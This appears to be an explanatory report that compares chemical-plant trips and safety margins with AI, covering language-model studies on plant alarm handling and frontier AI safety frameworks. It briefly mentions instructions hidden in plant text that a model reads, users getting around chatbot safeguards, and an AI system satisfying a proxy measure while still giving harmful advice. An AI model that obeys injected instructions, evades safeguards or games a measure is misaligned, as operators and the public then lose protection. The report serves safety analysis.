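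The relief valves worked, but they discharged into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum filled, its high-level alarm failed, and liquid erupted from the stack. The engine of an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour at 1:20. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. None of the contractors in the area was needed for the startup.

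#### Why operators kept the level high

BP emphasised afterwards that following the procedure would have prevented the explosion. That is true, but the crew had reasons for departing from it. The liquid level in the tower tended to swing during startup. If it fell too low, the tower could stop supplying liquid to the furnace, which might damage the furnace tubes or trip the furnace and end the startup. Operators therefore kept the level well above 50 per cent.

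The CSB examined computer records of 19 startups over five years, including the one that ended in the explosion. In 15 of them, the liquid rose above the instrument's range. The liquid passed the high-level alarm point 65 times and kept that alarm on for more than 50 hours in total, compared with nine times and about five hours for the low-level alarm. Pressure passed its alarm point in 14 of the startups. On the day of the accident, the heating rate was 73 °F an hour, above the limit of 50 °F, but most of the other startups exceeded 100 °F an hour.

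Managers had access to these records but did not investigate any of the 18 earlier startups as abnormal. By the calculation in the previous section, fourteen startups with the level out of range and no explosion rule out only an explosion risk above about 19 per cent per startup, though they may have seemed reassuring.

BP had set no safe upper limit for the level in the tower, although OSHA's rule requires safe limits. The company's computer programme for tracking excursions therefore had nothing to compare the level readings with, and nobody had switched on its reports to managers. A HAZOP of the procedure might have been more useful, since two experienced operators could have explained why crews ignored the 50 per cent setting.

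The tower also had no automatic trip for high level. One that shut off the feed would have prevented the overflow, but a trip at the backup alarm's 7.9 feet would have interrupted most of the earlier startups, and crews would soon have wanted to bypass it. A second instrument higher up the tower could have left room for the swings in level and still acted more than 100 feet below the top. It would have had to be independent and well maintained. Nine months after the overflow, another tower overfilled during startup at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, after a newly installed level instrument failed.

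### When shutting down is itself a risk

Stopping a process does not always make it safe. CSB describes a failed startup at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, in 2001 that sent an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic into a waste tank. The plastic decomposed, blocked the tank's vent and built up pressure. Twelve hours later, the cover blew off as workers tried to open it, killing three of them. At First Chemical's plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, a column exploded in 2002 after five weeks out of service, because steam had leaked through closed valves and heated the chemical left inside. A process therefore needs monitoring and limits designed for its state after a trip.

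Every trip also leads to another startup. By Amoco's figure, a day of startup is 10 times as dangerous as a day of normal running. At that rate, a startup that took two days would carry as much risk as 20 normal days. One extra restart a year would raise the annual risk by about 5 per cent, and 12 would raise it by about 60 per cent.

Lowering the reactor's trip from 143 to 140 °C might be worthwhile if it caused one extra restart a year, particularly if engineers doubted their estimate of how fast the temperature can rise. If it caused an extra restart every month, it would have to remove more than half of the risk in normal running to offset the risk from those restarts. That is unlikely because 143 °C already allows for the worst case in the calculation.

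This is a reason to prevent needless trips, but not to move the trip point closer to the safe limit. Besides improving the sensors, engineers can design a trip to stop only what it has to. In the reactor, the trip can close the feed, which removes the source of heat, and leave the coolant and stirrer running, so that restarting is easier than after a full shutdown.

The danger of a restart also should not persuade operators to keep a unit running through a real excursion, as crews did at Toledo and Martinez. Engineers should weigh the two risks earlier, when they choose the setpoint. Clarke argues that companies should not penalise operators for shutting down a unit when the situation has become too ambiguous for their comfort.

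Engineers also need to consider what people will do to avoid a trip. The furnace trip at Texas City protected the tubes from low flow, but crews avoided it by keeping the tower too full, and the tower had no trip for high level. A HAZOP team reviewing a new trip could ask operators how they would keep it from activating during a difficult startup, then check what protects the plant if they take that workaround too far.

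## Can AI models handle plant alarms before a trip?

Preventing a trip avoids a restart, but someone has to find the right correction between the alarm and the trip. Two studies from 2026 tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on this task in simulated plants. The better models prevented most of the trips, though one model also tripped a plant that needed no correction.

### What the models could see and do

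*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test plant based on a real chemical process. The plant trips if reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa, reactor temperature reaches 175 °C, or any of three vessels gets too full or too empty. The alarm limits are inside these trip limits, with deadbands and on-delays.

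A new alarm triggers the model at most once every 15 minutes, and there is also a check every two hours. The model receives a summary of the plant's measurements, including the distance to each trip limit and the estimated time until the plant reaches it. Its instructions rank five objectives: process safety, equipment integrity, keeping the plant running, product quality and economics. The model may not sacrifice a higher objective for a lower one.

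The model then chooses one action. It can change a setpoint, switch on one of two ready-made control schemes, run a prepared procedure such as a 25 per cent production cut, do nothing, or order a shutdown. It cannot move a valve directly. Before acting, it can test a choice in a simulator, which predicts the plant's behaviour without knowing the true disturbance.

A separate program, the validator, checks the size, range and timing of the action. For setpoint changes and new control schemes, it also simulates the next six hours with and without the change. It rejects an action that would cause a trip, bring one forward by more than six minutes, or use up too much of the pressure or temperature margin. The model may then revise its choice once.

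In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a fictional plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Its 22 alarms cover pressures, temperatures, levels, product quality and pump failures. Beyond the alarms, the plant has 11 interlocks, which this report calls trips, and six of them stop the whole plant. The AI model can change setpoints and the feed rate, start spare pumps, and request emergency cooling or venting.

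The model can also acknowledge an alarm, but this does not change the process or clear an interlock. One interlock cuts the reactor's heating and starts emergency cooling at 348 K (75 °C). It stays latched until the temperature falls below 345 K and someone requests a reset. The model may request the reset if the interlock has not stopped the plant, but it cannot change the trip setting or bypass the interlock. In a carefully run plant, someone would have to find the cause before the reset, but the simulator does not require this.

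### Trips prevented and wrong actions

Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times, with different measurement noise each time. Five needed no correction, and three involved a requested change of product grade that the basic control loops could not deliver. The other five would trip the plant without correction. Four of these involved a reactant imbalance, and the fifth was a loss of feed at maximum production.

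With only the basic control loops, the plant tripped in all 15 runs of those five scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, set to high reasoning effort, prevented all 15 trips and caused none in the other 24 runs. The plant's engineered advanced controls did equally well.

Across four model configurations, 3 of 156 runs ended in a trip. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort misdiagnosed a reactant imbalance as a sticking valve. The other two were GLM-5.2 runs. In one of these, the model replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, and in the other, it intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself.

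The models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that required no action, and did serious harm in one of them. But minor disturbances are probably far more common at a real plant than faults that threaten a trip. Suppose a plant would trip once a year without help, and a model prevents nine in ten of those trips but turns one in 60 harmless disturbances into a trip. If the plant has more than 54 harmless disturbances a year, the model causes more trips than it prevents. One bad run is too little evidence to estimate the real rate, but it shows why plants need to measure it.

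A fixed table of rules, such as cutting production when pressure becomes critical, prevented trips as well as the best model did. Switching on the ready-made control schemes was enough to prevent the trips. The model was much better at diagnosis, naming the true cause at some point in all 15 dangerous runs, compared with 2 for the rule table. That would help a repair crew, but the study does not show that reasoning was necessary to avoid the trips.

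Vyas and Mercangöz tested 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, including failed pumps, a restricted vent, a pressure sensor that read low, lost condenser cooling and a leaking drum. Without a model, 18 of them ended in a plant stop. The table shows how many ended in a stop with each model and each way of checking its proposals.

| Model | No check | Second call to the same model | Simulation | Rule checks | Rule checks and simulation |
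|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The models usually handled a single failed pump by starting the spare. The four scenarios with lost condenser cooling were much harder. No single action available to the model could keep the plant within its limits, so the right response was to call for help or shut down in a controlled way.

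Some actions made matters worse. When the drum was leaking, GPT-5 nano, running without a check, lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run instead of 46.

Each combination had only one run per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. All four models are small and well behind the best available in 2026, and stronger models might make fewer of these mistakes.

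### What happens without the checks

Alhazmi reran the 39 runs of Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort, first without the validator's simulation and then without the whole validator. The plant stayed within its limits in every run. In the original runs, the simulation had rejected nothing, and the simpler checks had rejected only three proposals, all at or just past a limit.

This is good evidence that the results did not depend on the validator, but weak evidence that a plant could do without it, since even a relief valve that has never opened may be necessary. Alhazmi removed the checks only for the strongest configuration. The checks had rejected 27 of GLM-5.2's proposals, and nobody knows what those would have done. The model's list of permitted actions and the plant's trips stayed in place throughout.

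In OperAItor, the checks made the most difference for Llama, the weakest model, and for the version of GPT-5 nano that could keep intervening. Rule checks, which require the model to cite evidence, name the hazard and follow the written procedure, cut Llama's plant stops from 13 to 7. Without checks, Llama did nothing about single pump failures, but with the rule checks it started the spare pump within 2.5 minutes. Filling in the required record may therefore have helped Llama more than having its bad proposals blocked.

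Asking the same model to review its own proposal was less reliable. It raised the number of stops in two of the five rows, and Vyas and Mercangöz warn that the two calls may share the same errors. A second alarm sent to the same operator has a similar weakness.

The checks also missed some failures. In Alhazmi's study, none of the three trips resulted from a proposal the validator had rejected. In the two GLM-5.2 cases, a series of individually acceptable actions gradually drove a vessel to its limit. A validator would have to check the whole series to catch that.

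### Can a model respond fast enough?

Alhazmi applied each accepted action after a simulated delay of three minutes, regardless of how long the model took. Using a fixed delay hardly mattered because the plant changed slowly. In one scenario, the first alarm came after 2.9 hours, and without intervention the plant tripped at about six hours.

The plant faults in OperAItor were often faster, but Vyas and Mercangöz paused the plant's clock while the model computed its response. If the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant stops about seven minutes later. In a separate test, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm this fault, which would leave the model about five minutes, or 300 seconds, to respond. GPT-5 nano averaged 28 seconds per decision with rule checks. Qwen and Mistral averaged 336 and 405 seconds with the simulation check on the researchers' hardware,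 so they would probably have been too late on a live plant.

A fast model could still respond to some alarms that would give people too little time. If the invented reactor heats up at 2 °C per minute, an alarm for an operator who needs 10 minutes would have to be set at 118 °C, which is inside the normal range. If a model took three minutes and the reactor took another three to respond, the alarm could be set at 140 − (2 + 2 × 6) = 126 °C. An automatic rule would be even faster, so the model would be useful mainly for faults that need a diagnosis.

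### What the simulations leave out

Accidents often involve misleading instrument readings. At Texas City, the level reading fell while the tower filled, and at Martinez the flow meter registered diesel that never reached the heater. Alhazmi injected no sensor faults. OperAItor includes one, a pressure reading that is 1.2 bar too low, but its interlocks use the plant's true state, so a bad sensor can affect the controller but not the trip.

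Alhazmi's summary compares flows in and out, which might have exposed the false level reading at Texas City, but the study did not test the summary on that kind of fault.

The checking simulations may also be wrong about a real plant. OperAItor's simulation is an exact copy of the plant it predicts, including any active faults. Alhazmi's simulation is more realistic because it lacks the true disturbance, and it sometimes predicted that an action was safe when the action later contributed to a trip. Neither simulation could predict the effect of an open valve, like the one at Martinez, if the valve were missing from its model.

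OperAItor's plant has only 22 alarms, whereas 203 different alarms sounded at Toledo in 75 minutes. A model can read a long list of alarms faster than a person, so it might help most during alarm floods, but this remains untested at Toledo's scale. Neither study compared its models with human operators.

The tests also leave out restarts. A run ends when the plant trips, and OperAItor only charges $20,000 for the shutdown and restart. Alhazmi's main measure counts an orderly shutdown as a failure, just like a trip, and the model's instructions discourage shutting down if the variable is expected to peak below its limit. None of the 156 runs ended in an orderly shutdown, and three ended in a trip. A better test would give credit for shutting down in time, because operators at Martinez kept troubleshooting for too long.

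### Why the trip stays outside the model's authority

If a model could move or bypass the trip, one wrong diagnosis could both cause a dangerous excursion and disable the protection against it. In OperAItor, an active interlock overrides the model's commands. Alhazmi's model also works below the safety system, and the study does not claim that the model meets a formal safety rating.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives the same advice and adds a security reason. Someone could hide instructions in the plant text that a model reads. A conventional trip doesn't read text, so this attack would not affect it.

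Other designs also use fixed rules. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), control passes to the safety system if the model finds no safe plan within a time limit, which works like a not-to-exceed limit measured in minutes. *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) uses fixed logic to settle conflicts between constraints, whatever the models propose.

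Even with a separate trip, some of the model's actions could be unsafe. A model that can increase the feed during an upset might make the temperature rise faster than the trip's margin allows for. A HAZOP would need to treat wrong actions by the model as possible causes, as it does operators' mistakes.

### Could a plant count the model as a layer of protection?

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) lists the conditions an operator's response must meet to count as an independent layer. The response must be independent and suit the hazard, and the operator must have enough time to make it. The site must also support the reliability it claims for the response, for example with drills, and audit the evidence. These are reasonable tests for a model too.

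The models in both studies would be hard to count as independent safeguards, because they act through the ordinary control system and largely rely on its measurements. Kenexis explains that the international standard for safety instrumented systems limits the risk reduction credited to that control system to a factor of 10 and sets conditions on its independence. An analyst should not credit a model that acts through the same system with another factor of 10, or count the model and the operator separately if both depend on the same alarm.

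The measured reliability also falls short of the usual one-in-ten failure rate for operators. OperAItor's best results cut plant stops from 18 to 5, a factor of 3.6. That figure depends on the mix of faults, and a model might earn credit for handling a failed pump but not lost condenser cooling. Alhazmi's best model had no failures in 15 dangerous runs, but these were five scenarios repeated with different noise. Even if the runs were independent, they would rule out only a failure rate above about 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 10 per cent at that confidence takes 29 successes in a row.

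More runs would be cheap, since 299 would cost about $700 at Alhazmi's cost of $2.32 each. If none failed, they would support a failure rate below 1 per cent, but only for the simulated faults. A plant would also need to test the model in real time, with faulty sensors and on its own equipment, and repeat those tests whenever the model changed. Because cloud providers may change a model without notice, Vyas and colleagues recommend recording the exact version and replaying past faults after every update.

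The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners are more cautious still, advising in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Alhazmi's results seriously challenge the view that such models are too erratic to act above a control loop, but they do not yet justify counting a model as an independent layer of protection. A plant could reasonably try a model as an adviser to its operators, and later let it make small, reversible changes, while designing its trips and relief valves as if the model were not there.

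## Where do AI developers already use tiered thresholds and margins?

AI developers set limits for their models in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. These describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company plans to have once a model acquires them. Developers usually commit to stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. Few of these thresholds are numerical, and most companies keep discretion over whether to halt.

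### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold sets the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

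In the invented reactor, 150 °C is comparable to a capability threshold, while a target of one accident in 10,000 years would be a risk threshold. Engineers can use the accident target to judge whether they have enough protection around the 150 °C threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies similarly decide what risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test than risks are to estimate.

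A simple model of one kind of attack shows how this could work:

added attacks per year = attempts per year × increase in success rate due to the model × P(safeguards fail)

Suppose a developer will accept 0.0001 added attacks a year, expects two attempts a year, and has safeguards that fail one time in 20. The model can then raise an attacker's chance of success by at most 0.0001 ÷ (2 × 0.05) = 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. A model that raised it by a full percentage point would need safeguards that fail at most one time in 200.

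These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. Koessler and colleagues call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and warn that a fixed risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. But a company that has not stated its acceptable risk can decide what to tolerate after seeing the test results. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

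Regulators also use a cruder trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues propose using such figures only to pick out models that need a closer look.

### Pairing each threshold with a safeguard

A developer could try to measure two quantities in the attack model: how much the AI helps an attacker, and how often the safeguards fail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls such measures key risk indicators and key control indicators. They are paired, so if the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a set value too. The developer should justify each pair with a model of how harm could occur, include a safety margin, and pause if it can't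 meet the control requirement.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54 per cent.

The assessment covers whether companies justify their threshold pairs under risk analysis and evaluation. The median score in that area was 17 per cent, and even the combined best scores reached only 39 per cent, the lowest of the four areas. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

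These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. They also measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Some of the texts have since changed, including Anthropic's, which was completely rewritten in February 2026. But a pair without a justification has the same weakness as a trip setting without a calculation, because nobody can tell whether the safeguard is strong enough for the hazard.

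### Early warnings, buffers and promises to stop

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, came closest to the way a plant sets margins. It included a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

Suppose a dangerous ability would appear at an effective compute of C. A sixfold buffer puts the warning at C ÷ 6. If the company tests at every fourfold increase, a model just short of the warning at one test will be at about 0.67C at the next, past the warning but still without the ability. If effective compute grew eightfold between tests, the model could pass C and reach 1.33C before the next test. The buffer serves the same purpose as the term in the reactor's trip formula that multiplies the rate of rise by the response time.

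This works only if the company can predict what a model will be able to do with six times the effective compute. In an October 2024 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it could not confidently predict this with its techniques, and that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It dropped the sixfold figure from the policy's second version. The May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold but had the required safeguards.

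Engineers who don't know how fast a reactor can heat up would normally assume the fastest credible rate and accept a wider margin. Anthropic could have done something similar, but that would have meant applying stronger safeguards earlier than necessary. It chose to rely on judgement instead, which is more flexible but harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no numerical buffer. It has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None has a formal early-warning level, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research.

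Anthropic has also changed its promise to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

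Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. A chemical plant rarely faces this problem, since shutting down its reactor doesn't make a competitor's reactor more likely to explode. The argument has some merit, but accepting it makes the limit depend on what rivals do. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risk against one another, their standards could weaken together.

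The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for the Critical level, and the framework called for a halt to further development until it had. This is a firmer stop than Anthropic's, but it applies only at the Critical level.

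Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has the clearest early warning. Its outer limits are called "critical capability levels", and the company also sets alert thresholds in its tests, meant to show when a model might reach one of those levels before the next round of testing. The thresholds therefore have to allow for progress between tests, as Anthropic's sixfold buffer did, but the framework does not set a standard gap between an alert threshold and a critical level.

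### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic calls its chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. The lower one concerns known weapons and the higher one concerns new weapons.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep its "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, continual searches for ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model |
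| CB-2 | Replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them |

Neither row includes a halt. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. At CB-2, they would require a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or cause catastrophic harm with a stolen model. Anthropic does not promise to meet them unilaterally.

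On 22 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from exercises in which teams used the model on research problems. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model.

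But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very useful for reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. The estimated time saved had nearly doubled in seven weeks, and readers could not tell how much further it had to rise. Anthropic avoids fixed tests because they may miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. A compromise would be to keep the overall judgement but also set a score, such as 5 out of 10 for feasibility, above which stronger safeguards apply whatever the judges conclude.

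Relying on human judgement also makes the assessment slower to repeat. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the earlier model, found that most of the case rested on weaknesses seen in exercises with experts and non-experts. Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May. Exercises with people are probably better than automated tests at revealing poor scientific judgement, but they take longer to organise.

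#### Safeguards that came before the threshold

Anthropic adds protection before a model reaches CB-2. Earlier in 2026, it judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards in biology, and has kept this arrangement since. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

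Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards used for Fable 5. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 were all above CB-1 and below CB-2, so the thresholds alone cannot explain the difference in protection. The expanded safeguards amount to a margin below CB-2, but that margin has no defined starting point.

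*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the two thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the obstacles to making a weapon. For example, a level might apply when a model can reliably solve one difficult step that used to need a specialist. Such a level would resemble the reactor's alarm at 136 °C. The added levels would also make it easier to see whether the company was treating similar models alike.

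Safeguards that act early can block harmless requests, much as early trips can shut down a plant unnecessarily. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. That figure does not measure how much protection was lost, if any, which depends on how many of the requests no longer blocked were harmless.

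In cybersecurity, Anthropic has chosen a wider margin for now. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless or borderline requests while the company works on their accuracy. As with a plant's sensors, better accuracy would allow a narrower margin without reducing protection.

### A legal requirement for a margin

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly calls for a safety margin. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of models that pose systemic risk can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria.

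Signatories to the Code must include the margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and account for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, a model's abilities may improve after the assessment, tests may miss some of what it can do, and people may get around the safeguards.

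Two of these have close counterparts in the reactor's trip calculation. Weak tests are a form of measurement error, and later improvements in ability are like the rise in temperature while the trip is acting. The third is closer to the chance that the trip fails, which engineers usually calculate separately. The Code gives no formula for combining the three and sets no minimum margin, so companies choose the numbers themselves, as they do under OSHA's process safety rule.

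Under the Code, signatories may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. California's SB 53 instead holds large developers to their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Precise limits would make a company easier to fine, so the law could discourage developers from publishing numerical limits unless regulators require them.

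### The SAFE AI Operating Point

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) describe the SAFE AI Operating Point, a proposal for an upper operating limit on AI systems. They argue that a capability threshold cannot by itself stop an AI system from going rogue, so they base the limit on five dimensions: capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics. They say nobody should build or deploy a system above this limit, whoever the users would be.

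This is stricter than the thresholds in company frameworks, which mostly allow a more capable model if it has stronger safeguards. It would correspond to a plant's safe limit, with the company thresholds somewhere inside that limit.

A list of dimensions does not yet give engineers a limit they could use. Each dimension would need a measurable quantity, a maximum permitted value, a way to test it, and a prescribed action. Capability and behaviour could at least have test scores. It is less clear what reading on "ethics" or "society" would require a shutdown, or whether a good result on governance could make up for a bad one on behaviour.

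Toh and Jain are more specific about who should have access to a model. They sort systems into three tiers using four measures. One measure is autonomy, scored from 0 for a system that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. Each system goes in the highest tier that any measure indicates. This is cautious, like setting the reactor's safe limit by its weakest part. A similar rule could determine how the five dimensions combine, but someone would still have to choose the limits.

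### How the thresholds compare with plant limits

| | Invented reactor | Anthropic's weapons thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| What people measure | Temperature, with an estimated error | Results of expert exercises and automated tests, which people then weigh together |
| How often | Continuously | Before major releases, with a broader risk report every three to six months |
| What happens at the limit | The trip closes the feed valve | The company applies stronger safeguards, with no required halt |

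A numerical threshold still requires judgement about measurement. Anthropic's automated research threshold includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation is plausibly responsible. Mowshowitz disputes the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3.

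An engineer with a limit of 2, a reading of 1.9 and that much uncertainty would already have acted. But the two figures may measure different things. Anthropic's policy distinguishes faster progress in AI capabilities from higher researcher productivity, and one does not necessarily double when the other does. In July 2026, the company clarified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been much slower without AI. The dispute resembles the confusion over process safety time, where people need to agree on what a figure covers before it is much use.

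Infrequent testing is less of a problem for a finished AI model than it would be for a reactor. A reactor's temperature can change in minutes, whereas a model's underlying abilities stay much the same until someone trains it further. Users can still get more out of the model with better tools or instructions, so an old test result may understate what it can do. Infrequent testing is a bigger problem during training, when abilities are changing and the company may already be using early versions internally. Anthropic's policy requires a separate analysis of some of these versions, within 30 days of a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Limits that act while a model is running need much faster measurements, which a later section covers.

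The greatest difference is that the reactor's trip acts automatically at 143 °C, without a manager first deciding whether the lost production is worthwhile. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The board and a separate trust must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

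That is more oversight than most companies describe. In the 2025 evaluation, Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive risk officer, while the median score was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Even so, the people deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold have to consider the consequences of a delay. Operators at Martinez faced a similar choice when their heater overheated, and they had no set temperature at which they had to stop.

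## How would nested limits be written as a safety specification for AI?

The thresholds in company frameworks depend on what a model can do, and people decide what happens when it crosses one. A limit that acts while an AI system is running, like a plant's trip, has to be precise enough for a machine to enforce. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general way to write such limits and to show that a system will keep to them. Plant limits fit this scheme fairly easily, at least for harms that build up at a known rate.

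### Guaranteed-safe AI

The proposal has three components. A world model predicts how the AI system's actions will affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that other people can audit. For the invented reactor, the specification might be that the temperature never exceeds 150 °C. The world model would describe how fast the mixture heats and cools, and the verifier would have to show that no permitted sequence of valve movements takes the temperature above that limit.

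Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance, because testers can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof covers every case in the world model, but the model itself may be wrong. If it has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a system that the verifier has proved safe will meet its specification with a probability of at least:

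(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a model of the reactor has one chance in 1,000 of being wrong in any given minute. A guarantee that depends on the model then has only a 24 per cent chance of remaining valid for 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes. If the model has one chance in a million of being wrong per minute, that figure rises to 99.9 per cent. A useful long-run guarantee therefore needs a very reliable world model, and a model that assumes little is easier to make reliable.

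The specification can be just as hard to get right. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could use something easier to measure instead, but an AI system that tries hard to satisfy that measure may succeed and still give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. A plant-style limit would be at about level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of narrow properties.

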